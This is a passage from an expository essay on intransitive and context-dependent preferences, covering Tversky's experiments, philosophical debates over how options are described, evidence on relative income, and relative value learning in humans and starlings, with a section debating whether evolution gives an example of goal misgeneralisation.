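Tversky also proves that an agent that compares options in this way is certain to avoid cycles only under strict conditions. Suppose the agent takes one characteristic at a time, applies some continuous, increasing function to the difference between the options, and adds up the results. If the options vary on three or more characteristics, the agent is certain to avoid cycles only if every function is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts twice as much. In that case, the agent could make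 the same choices by storing one number for each option. With two characteristics, the functions can be curved, but they must be the same curve up to a change of units. Our agent treats pay linearly but ignores small differences in peers' pay, so it fails this condition.

### Do people choose in cycles?

Tversky tested this with five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The average payoff rose along the series from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, but to choose by probability when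 the gambles were far apart in the series.

Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern in a first session. Over five weeks, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. People don't always choose the same way twice, so he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight had cyclic preferences. One participant chose each gamble over the next at least 75% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time.

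When Tversky doubled the steps in probability, the pattern became less common, as expected if people were ignoring small differences. In a group of 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles and 6 with the larger steps.

In another experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most. He then estimated how large a difference in ability each student would ignore, and built a set of applicants around that threshold. About 31% of the groups of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected if the students had consistent preferences but sometimes chose at random.

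These experiments can't show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected people who seemed prone to them and designed the options to bring them out. He said he was asking whether reliable cycles could occur, and under what conditions.

Researchers still disagree about whether he found any. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reexamined his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals.

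A person can look inconsistent because their ranking changes from day to day. Suppose someone has three moods, each equally common. In one they rank A above B above C, in another B above C above A, and in the last C above A above B. They are consistent in every mood. Over many choices, though, they take A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, which is a cycle by Tversky's definition.

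Choices among Tversky's five gambles are cyclic if someone prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, the fourth to the fifth, and the fifth to the first. A consistent ranking can include at most four of these preferences. So if changing moods only switch someone between consistent rankings, the percentages of the time they choose in line with each preference can't add up to more than 400%, apart from luck. For the participant described above they add up to 410%, but with only 20 choices for each pair, luck could easily account for the extra 10 points. Even this participant, whose choices look clearly cyclic, may therefore have had a consistent ranking on each occasion.

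*Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reports that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Ranyard and Taylor fitted a simplified version of his difference model to six replications. The model can produce consistent or cyclic preferences, depending on its parameters. The argument has continued, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares rival accounts of how cycles arise.

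Tversky doubted that cyclic choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing two houses one characteristic at a time is easier than working out what each is worth overall, and it usually gives the right answer. Someone who relies on this shortcut assumes that the world is "not designed to take advantage" of it, but Tversky designed his experiments to do so. Similarly, the cycling agent made no mistakes by following its rule in training, where peers' incomes never differed by 15, but a recruiter who knows the rule can find the jobs on which it fails.

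Most of his participants, however, said that people's preferences should not be cyclic, and some found it hard to believe that theirs had been. Tversky also cites evidence that people tend to change their choices when someone shows them a cycle, which suggests that they regard the cycle as a mistake. But one student who heard the threshold rule explained thought it was a reasonable way to choose.

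### When the menu changes an option's worth

The cycling agent values job A at 60 when the alternative is B and at 10 when the alternative is C. Other agents also value an option based on what else is available. This doesn't always change the ranking. For example, an agent that subtracts the menu's average pay from each job's pay still ranks the jobs in the same order.

In other cases, adding an option can reverse the order of the rest. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, model an agent that stores no fixed worth for an option. It remembers past situations, the options each one offered, and which of them were acceptable. When it sees a new menu, it gives more weight to situations whose menus overlap with the new one. If an option was equally common in all these situations, its desirability is

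Σ p(acceptable | option, situation) × p(situation | menu)

where the sum runs over the remembered situations.

Suppose an agent remembers a village and a city and has two job offers. The modest job pays less but puts it ahead of its peers, and the lucrative job pays more but leaves it behind them. In this invented example, the modest job was acceptable 90% of the time in the village and 30% in the city, while the lucrative job was acceptable 20% of the time in the village and 80% in the city. The two offers together remind the agent mostly of the village, so the village gets a weight of 0.7 and the city gets 0.3. The modest job scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the lucrative job scores 0.38.

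Adding a supermarket job, which the agent has seen only in the city and hardly ever found acceptable, changes the weights to 0.3 for the village and 0.7 for the city. The modest job falls to 0.48, the lucrative job rises to 0.62, and the agent switches to it. This breaks property α, the condition that taking away an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice.

But the switch may be sensible, because the supermarket job is evidence that the agent is in a city. Hudík discusses a similar example, in which a patient prefers one doctor to another until she learns that the first also offers homeopathy. She has no interest in homeopathy, but the offer lowers her opinion of the doctor's ordinary treatment. Srivastava and Schrater argue that many choices that behavioural economists have called irrational make sense once we know their history. This defence works only while the menu is good evidence.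 If a supermarket opens a branch in the village, the agent will choose as if it were in the city and lose the best field.

### When do two options count as different?

So far, "inconsistent" has meant that no ranking of fully described options fits the agent's choices. But it is hard to say what counts as a full description. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells an example from Sen that shows why. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one.

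The guest's choices form the same kind of cycle as the job agent's, but the guest is being polite and the job agent is following a faulty shortcut. We can distinguish them only by finding out what each is trying to do. This supports Sen's claim that consistency depends on something outside the choices. In a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (online 2012), he concludes that the idea is bizarre, though he accepts that there are still practical reasons to use conditions of internal consistency.

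One response is to include the outside information in the theory. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) propose judging whether a ranking can explain a person's choices given the norms that person follows. The guest's norm might be "never take the bigger of two apples". This rules out the big apple when the alternative is the small one, so a ranking with the big apple first, the orange second and the small apple last explains all of the guest's choices.

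The other response is to redescribe the options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would look cowardly. If staying home when he could have visited Rome and staying home when he could have gone mountaineering are different outcomes, Maurice has a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

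But this trick always works. If we split job A in two, the job agent's ranking is A when the alternative was C, then C, then B, then A when the alternative was B. More generally, if we label every outcome with the alternative to it, each labelled outcome appears in only one pairwise choice. No outcome then links two choices, so there can't be a cycle. Under this description, no pairwise choices, however foolish, could count as inconsistent.

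Before we can say that a money pump made an agent lose money for nothing, we have to decide which outcomes are the same. The recruiter argued that the agent ended up where it began, with less money. But if A with C turned down differs from A with B turned down, the agent has not returned to where it began, and it has paid 3 for something it supposedly wanted.

Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. The first is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the distinction gives them no reason to prefer either. Job A has the same pay and peers whichever offer the job agent turned down, so the agent fails both tests unless there is some reason to care which offer that was.

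These tests also make the villager's case less clear. Adding peers' pay to the notebook removed the reversal, but Broome's standard allows this only if peers' pay is a good reason to prefer one job to another. It was a good reason in the village, but in the city it doesn't affect what the villager can buy. Someone who thinks that enjoying a lead over one's colleagues is no reason to prefer a job would have to leave the column out, and the reversal would then be a real inconsistency.

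Many philosophers and economists would object that rationality should not limit what people may care about. Mamou calls their view moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. On this view, any preferences are acceptable, however strange, as long as they are consistent with one another. In *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this position is unstable, because its defenders must either allow every redescription of the options, in which case consistency places no limit on practical choices, or forbid some and thereby treat certain preferences as irrational in themselves.

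Mamou discusses a reply by James Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he cares how mountaineering compares with staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it but doesn't care about that comparison, his preferences are irrational after all. To check, Dreier would ask him to compare outcomes he could never choose between, such as mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome".

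We can ask the job agent to choose between A with C turned down and A with B turned down. Both pay 60 among peers who earn 50, so the agent's rule ranks them equally. The redescription gave the agent a strong preference between these two outcomes, which it doesn't have under its own rule. By this standard the cycle is genuine, and we didn't have to decide what the agent ought to care about.

Mamou thinks Dreier's test can give the wrong result for people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and Rome, but she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. The comparison that matters for her is between Rome and home, so the question that vindicates Maurice would make her look irrational when she isn't. Dreier could ask about every possible comparison, but then people would have to examine a great many impossible choices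 before they could call themselves rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description already contains everything the agent cares about, so we can't use it to choose the description. He proposes a separate theory for that.

An observer who wants to predict an agent's choices has a more practical reason to reject some descriptions. Suppose the agent gets a fourth offer, job D. If the observer labels every outcome with the rejected alternative, job D creates six new outcomes, and the observer can't tell from the old choices how the agent ranks them. By contrast, "own pay minus peers' pay" predicts what the villager will do. The cycling agent's threshold rule is the best predictor of its choices, and it correctly predicts that the agent will cycle again.

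## Did people learn to care about relative income in a different environment?

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed university students, faculty and staff about a choice much like the villager's. *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility* (Clark, Frijters and Shields, 2008) describes the question. Respondents chose between state A, which matches job X ($50,000 a year while others average $25,000), and state B, which matches job Y ($100,000 while others average $200,000). Solnick and Hemenway stressed in the questionnaire that prices were the same in both states.

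About half of the respondents preferred half the real income if it was higher relative to what others earned. The share varies with the amounts. In one set of answers to Solnick and Hemenway's questions, 33% chose the lower real income when the choice was between $50,000 and $100,000, but 48% chose it when the choice was between $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and $400,000 while others earned $800,000.

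Clark and colleagues use a formula that helps to show how much someone must care about relative income to choose A:

U = β₁ ln(y) + β₂ ln(y / y*)

Here y is a person's own income and y* is the average income of the people they compare themselves with. β₁ is the weight on what income buys, and β₂ is the weight on relative income, y/y*. Choosing A over B halves y, which lowers utility by β₁ ln 2. It also raises relative income from a half to two, which raises utility by β₂ ln 4, or 2β₂ ln 2. So a person chooses A if β₂ is more than half of β₁. Someone who chooses B may still care about relative income, but not enough to give up half their purchasing power.

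People care about being ahead in some things more than in others. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared about relative standing most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for vacation time. Robin Hanson's blog post *Mea Culpa* summarises similar surveys, including a Swedish one in which people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety compared.

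These choices are hypothetical, so respondents give up nothing by making them. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* concludes from new survey results that people do not really want a high relative income at the expense of real income.

### Reported satisfaction

Studies of life satisfaction and job satisfaction estimate both weights from people's actual incomes. Because the formula can also be written as (β₁ + β₂) ln(y) − β₂ ln(y*), β₁ must be zero if other people's income lowers satisfaction as much as one's own income raises it. In that case, a pay rise for everyone would not make anyone more satisfied.

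Clark and colleagues review two studies with this result, one of job satisfaction in Britain and one of life satisfaction in Canadian neighbourhoods. Erzo Luttmer found that among Americans with the same income, those in richer areas were less satisfied, and other researchers found the same in 18 Latin American countries.

Most of these researchers had to guess whom people compare themselves with, but John Knight and Lina Song asked them. In their survey of 9,200 Chinese households, 68% of respondents said they mainly compared themselves with people in their own village. Among people with the same income in equally rich villages, those who thought they earned much more than the village average were about one point happier, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who thought they earned much less. Some of this gap may come from temperament, since gloomy people may underrate both their happiness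 and their relative income.

The measured effect of relative income depends on whose income researchers assume people compare theirs with. *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being* tests three comparison incomes in large American and global surveys: the median for a person's area, the median for their demographic group, and the income that a machine learning model predicts for them. The predicted income gave the largest effect and the area median the smallest. The area median may understate the effect of comparison because richer areas often have better public services, which make people more satisfied.

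The University of Oxford's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide but social capital can buffer its effects* reports a gap of almost one point on a 0–10 scale between people of lower and higher income rank. In 80% of countries, knowing how many people earned more than someone gave a better prediction of their life evaluation than knowing how much more those people earned. The villager's reward depends on the size of the gap between the villager and others, so it may be the wrong model for people in most countries. But within a country, anyone who moves up in rank also has more money, so the effects of rank and income are hard to separate.

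*No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Sommet, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies of more than 11 million people and found no overall effect of living in a more unequal area on either outcome. Relative income could still matter, because the villager's learned reward doesn't change with the spread of its peers' incomes if its own income and their average stay the same.

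### What people do

Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *Choosing Your Pond*, studied 1,080 American medical students who were about to rank hospital training programmes. The programmes paid similar salaries in cities with different living costs and income distributions, so choosing a city also meant choosing a relative income. The researchers combined the students' choices with surveys of their beliefs about each city, and gave some of them new information. They conclude that the students cared about relative income, and that single students had different preferences from those with partners. This is probably the closest equivalent to the choice between jobs X and Y, because the decision was real and pay was roughly constant.

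Alexandre Mas studied pay disputes between police unions and towns in New Jersey that were decided by an outside arbitrator. Police solved 12% more crimes per capita when the union won than when it lost. Mas takes this as evidence that workers compare their pay with a reference point, though that point need not be anyone else's pay.

The forum post *people barely care about relative income* argues that anyone who wants to be richer than their neighbours can move to a poorer neighbourhood or country, but few people do, and those who do usually have another obvious reason. This is good evidence against a strong desire to be richer than whoever lives nearby, but weaker evidence against caring about relative income in general, because moving to a poorer country usually means accepting lower pay. And a migrant to a rich country who still compares herself with her old neighbours has raised her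 relative income by leaving.

People's choices can also differ from what their reported satisfaction would predict, without either being wrong. Knight and Song's results suggest that relative income matters at least twice as much as actual income for happiness, which is at least four times the weight needed to choose A over B. If everyone had these weights and chose whatever would make them happiest, nobody would choose B. The weights come from rural China and may not apply to American academics, but people anywhere may fail to predict how they will feel. In 1991, shortly after reunification, East Germans overestimated how satisfied they would be later. Clark and colleagues suggest that this was because East Germans did not expect their standard of comparison to change. Someone might take job Y for the money and be surprised by how much their colleagues' salaries bother them. Or they might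 expect to be bothered and take job Y anyway, because they want the money for something other than their own happiness.

### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness does not seem to rise as the country gets richer. In the United States, real income per person almost doubled between 1973 and 2004, while average happiness stayed about the same. This could be because happiness depends on relative income, which cannot rise for everyone at once.

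People also get used to their own income. A study of about 8,000 West Germans found that four years after a rise in income, its effect on life satisfaction was 42% of what it was after one year. Clark and colleagues use findings like these to make a rough calculation. If two-thirds of the benefit of income comes from being ahead of others, that part cancels out when everyone gets richer. If people then get used to their higher income and lose 60% of the remaining third, about 13% of the original effect is left. Easterlin (2003) also argues that more income doesn't make people happier for long, although events such as marriage, divorce and serious disability have lasting effects.

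But income does seem to have some effect of its own. Life satisfaction rose considerably in East Germany as incomes grew after 1991, and British lottery winners reported less mental stress. *On relative income and life satisfaction* compares 101 countries and finds that relative income matters less, and absolute income more, in rich countries than in poor ones. The usual explanation implies that relative income should matter more in rich countries, because people there have already met their basic needs.

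The flat line may also be due more to how happiness works and is measured than to income. The American survey has only three possible answers, from "not too happy" to "very happy", so average reported happiness can't keep rising with income. And if happiness measures people's conditions against a standard that rises as those conditions improve, as Rayo and Becker propose, it would stay flat even if people were getting more and more of what they wanted.

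### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

The evidence suggests that many people care somewhat about relative income, but it doesn't show where they learned to care about it or whether anything has gone wrong. AI researchers and bloggers have argued about these questions because evolution looks like a real case of a training process that produced intelligent agents with the wrong goal.

The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, sets out the usual argument that evolution failed. Applied to relative income, it goes like this:

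1. In ancestral conditions, people who got ahead of their peers left more descendants.
2. Selection therefore favoured people who found being ahead rewarding.
3. Being ahead no longer leads to more descendants.
4. People still pursue it, and do so competently.

If all four premises are true, and we treat reproduction as the intended reward, then caring about relative income is goal misgeneralisation. The surveys support only the fourth premise. Foragers had no salaries, so the first must be about something like rank or access to food. Demographers could test the third by checking whether people with higher relative incomes have more children.

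Eli Tyre draws a more optimistic lesson in the forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. People recognise and pursue status in cultures with very different status markers, including internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre contrasts this with heterosexual men's attraction to particular physical features, which persists even when a man knows a woman is infertile. The desire for status seems to be aimed at something abstract, and it survived a large change of environment.

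Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed his claim. He now suggests only that evolution can sometimes give an organism an abstract concept as a long-term goal, not that it aligned humans. A common objection is that we may call something "status" because people pursue it, in which case it's no surprise that they still pursue status. One commenter said that learning that grooming is a sign of status in some primates hadn't made him want to be groomed.

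dynomight tries to avoid this problem by considering only goals that would plausibly have helped our ancestors reproduce, and then scores how strongly people still pursue each one. The scores are admittedly made up, but status gets 10 out of 10, parenting gets 7, and the average is 8.2. On this view, evolution did well at making people pursue these goals but badly at choosing goals that would add up to reproduction in a new environment. Sperm donation is the clearest example. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, but few men have any desire to copy him.

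So Tyre's argument doesn't contradict the usual one, because the same drive can count as a success if the intended goal was status and a failure if it was reproduction. Relative income could also fail as a proxy for status, since other people in the city may not care what the villager's colleagues earn.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to treating evolution as the training process. Evolution built the reward system, but each person trains from scratch in the environment where they live, so no one trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. When someone eats ice cream, their brain produces a reward that makes them more likely to eat it again, so they learn to like exactly what was rewarded. If someone who has always lived in a city finds it rewarding to be ahead of their peers, then on Pope's view they haven't misgeneralised by pursuing that.

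Pope's view would still allow misgeneralisation within a lifetime. Suppose a school gives prizes to the best students in each class, and a pupil learns to care about beating her classmates. If she later chooses a worse job because she can be the best employee there, she has carried a goal from one environment to another. The villager who learned to value being ahead and then moved to the city is another example.

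One reply to Pope is that natural selection and lifetime learning can both count as training. Selection shaped the system that does the learning, much as a language model's long training shapes how it responds to a particular conversation. Another reply is that even if the person learned correctly, the built-in reward may be the wrong one for the new environment. In that case, the person is more like the job-hunting program whose programmer specified the wrong reward than like the agent that followed an anti-expert.

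Kaj Sotala disputes the first step of the evolutionary argument. He argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. For example, selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that make neither. By contrast, a program that learns to play Go is rewarded for winning throughout its training. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this argument. It compares four definitions of fitness and concludes that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. If Sotala is right, there was no single intended goal for people to depart from.

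Others do describe selection as aiming at something. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that in sexual species, selection in effect optimises a gene's share of the species' descendants, rather than the total number of descendants. But whether or not evolution had a goal, a person can have inherited a concern for relative income that used to be useful and no longer is. Sotala himself accepts that drives can persist while their consequences change, perhaps drastically. He rejects the stronger claim that human evolution shows AI systems will by default depart catastrophically from their training, but the point about relative income doesn't depend on that claim.

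Another suggestion is that human values are learned estimates of future reward. In animals, dopamine cells come to respond to a light that reliably precedes food. People may similarly learn to value freedom, money or a high salary because these have led to rewards before. If so, relative income has only a learned value, as it does for the grain-loving villager, and concern about it should fade in the same way. The evidence is mostly from animals and simple rewards, and nobody has shown directly that people learn to value abstract ideas this way. Learned values can also differ from what the reward system would respond to. For example, heroin would be intensely rewarding to most people, but those who have never tried it generally don't want it.

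### Does relative income still buy things?

There may be nothing to explain if relative income is still useful. Suppose a household spends a share s of its income on a home in an area where nobody can build more, and rents there rise in proportion to the neighbours' average income y*. It spends the rest on goods whose prices don't depend on the neighbours. A standard formula for how well off it is, leaving out constants, is

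U = (1 − s) ln(y) + s ln(y / y*)

This is the formula from the surveys, with β₁ = 1 − s and β₂ = s, but this household cares only about what it consumes. If its peers at work are also its neighbours, it should choose job X over job Y whenever s is more than one-third.

Data on incomes and satisfaction alone can't distinguish this household from one that enjoys being ahead of others. Clark and colleagues point out that unobserved prices can often explain the same facts as a concern with relative income. Partners and school places may have a similar effect, even though they have no posted price. In an interview with Harvard Magazine, Solnick and Hemenway suggest that people resist paying for schools in other districts because it would help their own children's competitors.

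Competition for such things can't be the whole explanation. Solnick and Hemenway told their respondents that prices would be the same in both states, although some may not have believed it or may have been thinking about partners or schools. British workers also report lower job satisfaction when other members of their household earn more, holding their own wage constant. A partner's higher wage helps the household afford a better home, so it should not make anyone less satisfied if competition for housing were the only reason to care.

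Housing and schools play no role in laboratory experiments. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants pay to destroy one another's money. Most did so, and the average participant lost half of her earnings this way. They destroyed richer participants' money more often, but they may have done so because they thought the differences were unfair. In another experiment, researchers scanned the brains of pairs of people who did the same task and learned what both had earned. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, depended on relative pay, and absolute pay made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for relative pay.

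These results suggest that people respond to relative income even when it brings them no material benefit. But participants spend only a short time in a laboratory and may bring in habits that are useful outside it. The experiments therefore can't show whether people inherit their concern for relative income, or whether it would fade if relative income stopped being useful.

Changes in how cities allocate things like school places could provide better evidence. Suppose a city replaces school catchment areas with a lottery, so parents no longer need to outbid their neighbours for a home near a good school. If parents cared about their neighbours' incomes because of school places, they should gradually care less, while residents without children should change little, apart from any effect of falling rents. If parents who understand the lottery still care just as much many years later, competition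 for school places can't explain their concern. Researchers could also survey the medical students again once the single ones have found partners. If their preferences become like those of the students who already had partners, dating would explain the difference between the two groups, but any remaining concern would need another explanation.

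## What happens when learned values are carried into a new choice?

Psychologists can study on a small scale how the environment in which people learn rewards affects their later choices. They control what each option pays and which other options people see alongside it. They then run a transfer test, in which they offer the same options in new combinations. People who remember what each option paid should have no trouble choosing the one that pays more, but people who remember only how an option compared with the one it was originally paired with will sometimes choose the one that pays less.

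Suppose the villager has spent a year in each of the two jobs. In job X it earned 50,000 and was ahead of all its colleagues, and in job Y it earned 100,000 and was behind them all. Both firms now offer the villager its old salary to work alone from home. It will take Y if it remembers the salaries, but it may take X if it remembers being ahead in X and behind in Y, even though it would no longer have colleagues to compare itself with in either job.

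### One euro and ten cents

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, ran a test of this kind with 60 people. Participants saw abstract symbols in pairs and picked one from each pair. The symbols in one pair paid either 1 euro or nothing, and those in another paid either 10 cents or nothing. The symbols in the third pair lost either 1 euro or nothing, and those in the fourth lost either 10 cents or nothing. One symbol in each pair produced its win or loss 75% of the time and the other 25%, and participants had to learn by trial and error which was better. Each session showed every pair 20 times, mixed in with the others, and the pairings stayed the same throughout.

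After two sessions, participants took an unannounced transfer test. They saw all 28 possible pairs of the eight symbols from the last session, each pair four times, and had to pick the symbol with the higher value. They got no feedback, so they could rely only on what they had already learned. No money was at stake, but the researchers encouraged them to choose as if it were.

The better symbol from the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the 1-euro pair was worth 25 cents. Across all the pairs in which each symbol appeared, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol only 41% of the time. Bavard and colleagues also found inversions, where participants preferred the symbol worth less, in direct choices between two symbols.

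Someone who prefers the 7.5-cent symbol need not have cyclic preferences. Their stored values are in the wrong order, but storing one value per symbol cannot produce a cycle. We also don't need to ask, as Sen would, what the participants were trying to do, because they were instructed to earn as much as possible.

### Three ways to store an outcome

Bavard and colleagues compared several models of what the participants had learned. In the three main ones, a person keeps a number Q for each symbol and updates it after each outcome:

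Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Here R is the outcome as the person encodes it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After many trials, Q settles near the average of R. The models differ only in how they calculate R.

In the ABSOLUTE model, R is the amount of money in euros, so winning 10 cents counts as 0.1 and losing a euro counts as −1.

In the RELATIVE model, R is 1 for the better of a pair's two possible outcomes and 0 for the worse. Winning 10 cents therefore counts as much as winning a euro, and so does losing nothing when the alternative was a loss. This is a form of relative value encoding, which stores an outcome's value by comparison with the other outcomes in its context. The model combines range adaptation, which rescales outcomes to fit the pair's range, with a shift in the zero point that makes an avoided loss count as a success.

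The HYBRID model mixes the two:

R = w × (relative outcome) + (1 − w) × (absolute outcome)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. It averaged about 0.5 in the transfer test. The table shows the number each model would eventually store for each symbol.

| Symbol | ABSOLUTE | RELATIVE | HYBRID, w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
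| Wins €1, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% of the time | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% of the time | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses 10 cents, 75% of the time | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1, 25% of the time | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loses €1, 75% of the time | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

At this weight, the 7.5-cent symbol gets 0.41 and the 25-cent symbol gets 0.25. To find how much relative encoding the inversion needs, we can compare the two for any w. The 25-cent symbol always gets 0.25, because winning a euro counts as 1 on both scales. The 7.5-cent symbol comes out ahead when

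0.75w + 0.075(1 − w) > 0.25

which is true when w is above about 0.26. So a person who gives three-quarters of the weight to the money and one-quarter to the comparison is already close to choosing the wrong symbol.

The ABSOLUTE model can't produce this inversion. The RELATIVE model predicts too strong an inversion because it assigns equal value to all four symbols that were the better option in their pairs. Participants' choices fell between the two models' predictions, and the HYBRID model fitted those choices best overall.

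### Could a euro just feel too small?

An older explanation for the inversion is that people get less and less extra satisfaction from larger amounts, which doesn't require any comparison with a partner. If winning a euro feels less than three times as good as winning 10 cents, then a 25% chance of a euro is worth less than a 75% chance of 10 cents.

Bavard and colleagues tested this idea too. It fitted slightly better than the HYBRID model in their first experiment, with 20 people, but clearly worse in their second, with 40. On half the trials in the second experiment, participants saw what the rejected symbol would have paid, which makes the symbols easier to compare.

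Choices between gains and losses are a better test. Perceiving a euro as smaller than it is can't make a loss seem better than a gain, but the HYBRID model can value a loss above a gain. In the table, the symbol that sometimes loses 10 cents has a value of 0.36, while the one that sometimes wins 10 cents has a value of 0.14. For this pair, the inversion needs a weight of only about 0.09. The 2018 paper describes such an inversion, but the percentages printed beside it, 42% for the losing symbol and 56% for the winning one, are in the opposite order, so it's safer not to count this as evidence.

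Better evidence comes from data from James Gold and colleagues, which Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. Some pairs of symbols could win money or nothing, and others could lose money or nothing. In the transfer test, participants chose between the worse symbols from the winning pairs and the better symbols from the losing pairs. They picked the symbol from the winning pair in only 40% of these choices, so they usually preferred an option that could only lose money to one that could only make it. Of the 75 participants, 47 had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, so the exact figure may not apply to people in general.

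### The same reward beside a worse partner

Another way to rule out diminishing satisfaction is to make every win the same size. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017), every option gave either a fixed reward or nothing, and participants saw the outcomes of both options after each choice.

In one experiment, participants chose between options A and B, which paid 60% and 10% of the time, and between C and D, which paid 80% and 70% of the time. They learned to choose A over B and C over D. The researchers then offered A against C without warning. The first time participants faced this new choice, they preferred A, although C paid more often. They went through the procedure eight times, with new options each time.

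Klein and colleagues explain this with a model that learns the difference between the two options of a pair. After each trial, it compares the difference in outcomes with the difference it expected:

error = (outcome of chosen option − outcome of rejected option) − expected difference

This difference settles near 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for A and near 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for C, so A looks better. This is the villager's calculation of own income minus peers' income, with one partner in place of the peers.

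The RELATIVE model can't explain the result. In both pairs, the worst outcome is no reward and the best is one reward, so rescaling the outcomes to run from 0 to 1 leaves them unchanged. The model would store 0.6 for A and 0.8 for C, and choose C. "Relative value encoding" therefore covers at least two processes: rescaling an outcome by the range of its context, and subtracting the alternative's outcome, as the villager in the work-from-home example did.

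Two earlier experiments by Klein and colleagues help rule out confusion as an explanation. In one part, participants faced a new choice between an option that paid 70% of the time and one that paid 50%. Each had paid 20 percentage points more often than its partner during learning. Participants showed no reliable preference, as the model predicts, but they might only have been confused by the sudden change. In another part, two options both paid 80% of the time, but one had a partner that paid 20% of the time and the other had a partner that paid 60%. Participants preferred the one with the worse partner. Confusion could not create this preference, because it would make people choose at random.

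Participants got feedback on the new choices, so they could correct themselves, but they needed several trials to start favouring the 70% option over the 50% option. Between the two 80% options, a slight preference for the one with the worse partner persisted into the second half of the new choices in one experiment, with a hint of it in the other. If the villager took job X for this reason, a few pay slips might not change its mind.

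In one of these experiments, 24 participants made their choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, which is involved in learning from rewards, rose when the chosen option did well. It fell when the rejected option did well or when participants already expected a large difference between the two. An error signal for learning the difference in value between options should behave this way. The researchers found no comparable signal for learning absolute values, though a scanner can easily miss a weak one.

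### Starlings waiting for food

Relative preferences also appear in animals that have never compared two options side by side. In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) review experiments from their laboratory in which starlings pecked coloured keys and then waited for food.

The birds trained in two settings. One had key A, with a wait of 5 seconds, and key B, with a wait of 10 seconds. The other had key C, also with a wait of 10 seconds, and key D, with a wait of 20 seconds. The keys appeared one at a time, so the birds never chose between them during training. Then the researchers offered two keys at once.

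| Choice | Wait | Rank in training | What the birds chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or C | 10 s or 10 s | Worse or better | C |
| A or C | 5 s or 10 s | Better or better | A |
| B or C, after training with longer waits for C and D | 10 s or 14 s | Worse or better | No preference |

When the waits were equal, the birds preferred the key that had been the better one in its setting. When both keys had been the better one, they preferred the shorter wait, so they had not completely forgotten the waits. In the last test, the birds were trained with waits of 14 seconds for C and 28 seconds for D. Having been the better key in its setting then roughly made up for C's 40% longer wait. Birds that met the 10-second and 14-second keys in the same setting preferred the 10-second one, so they could tell the waits apart.

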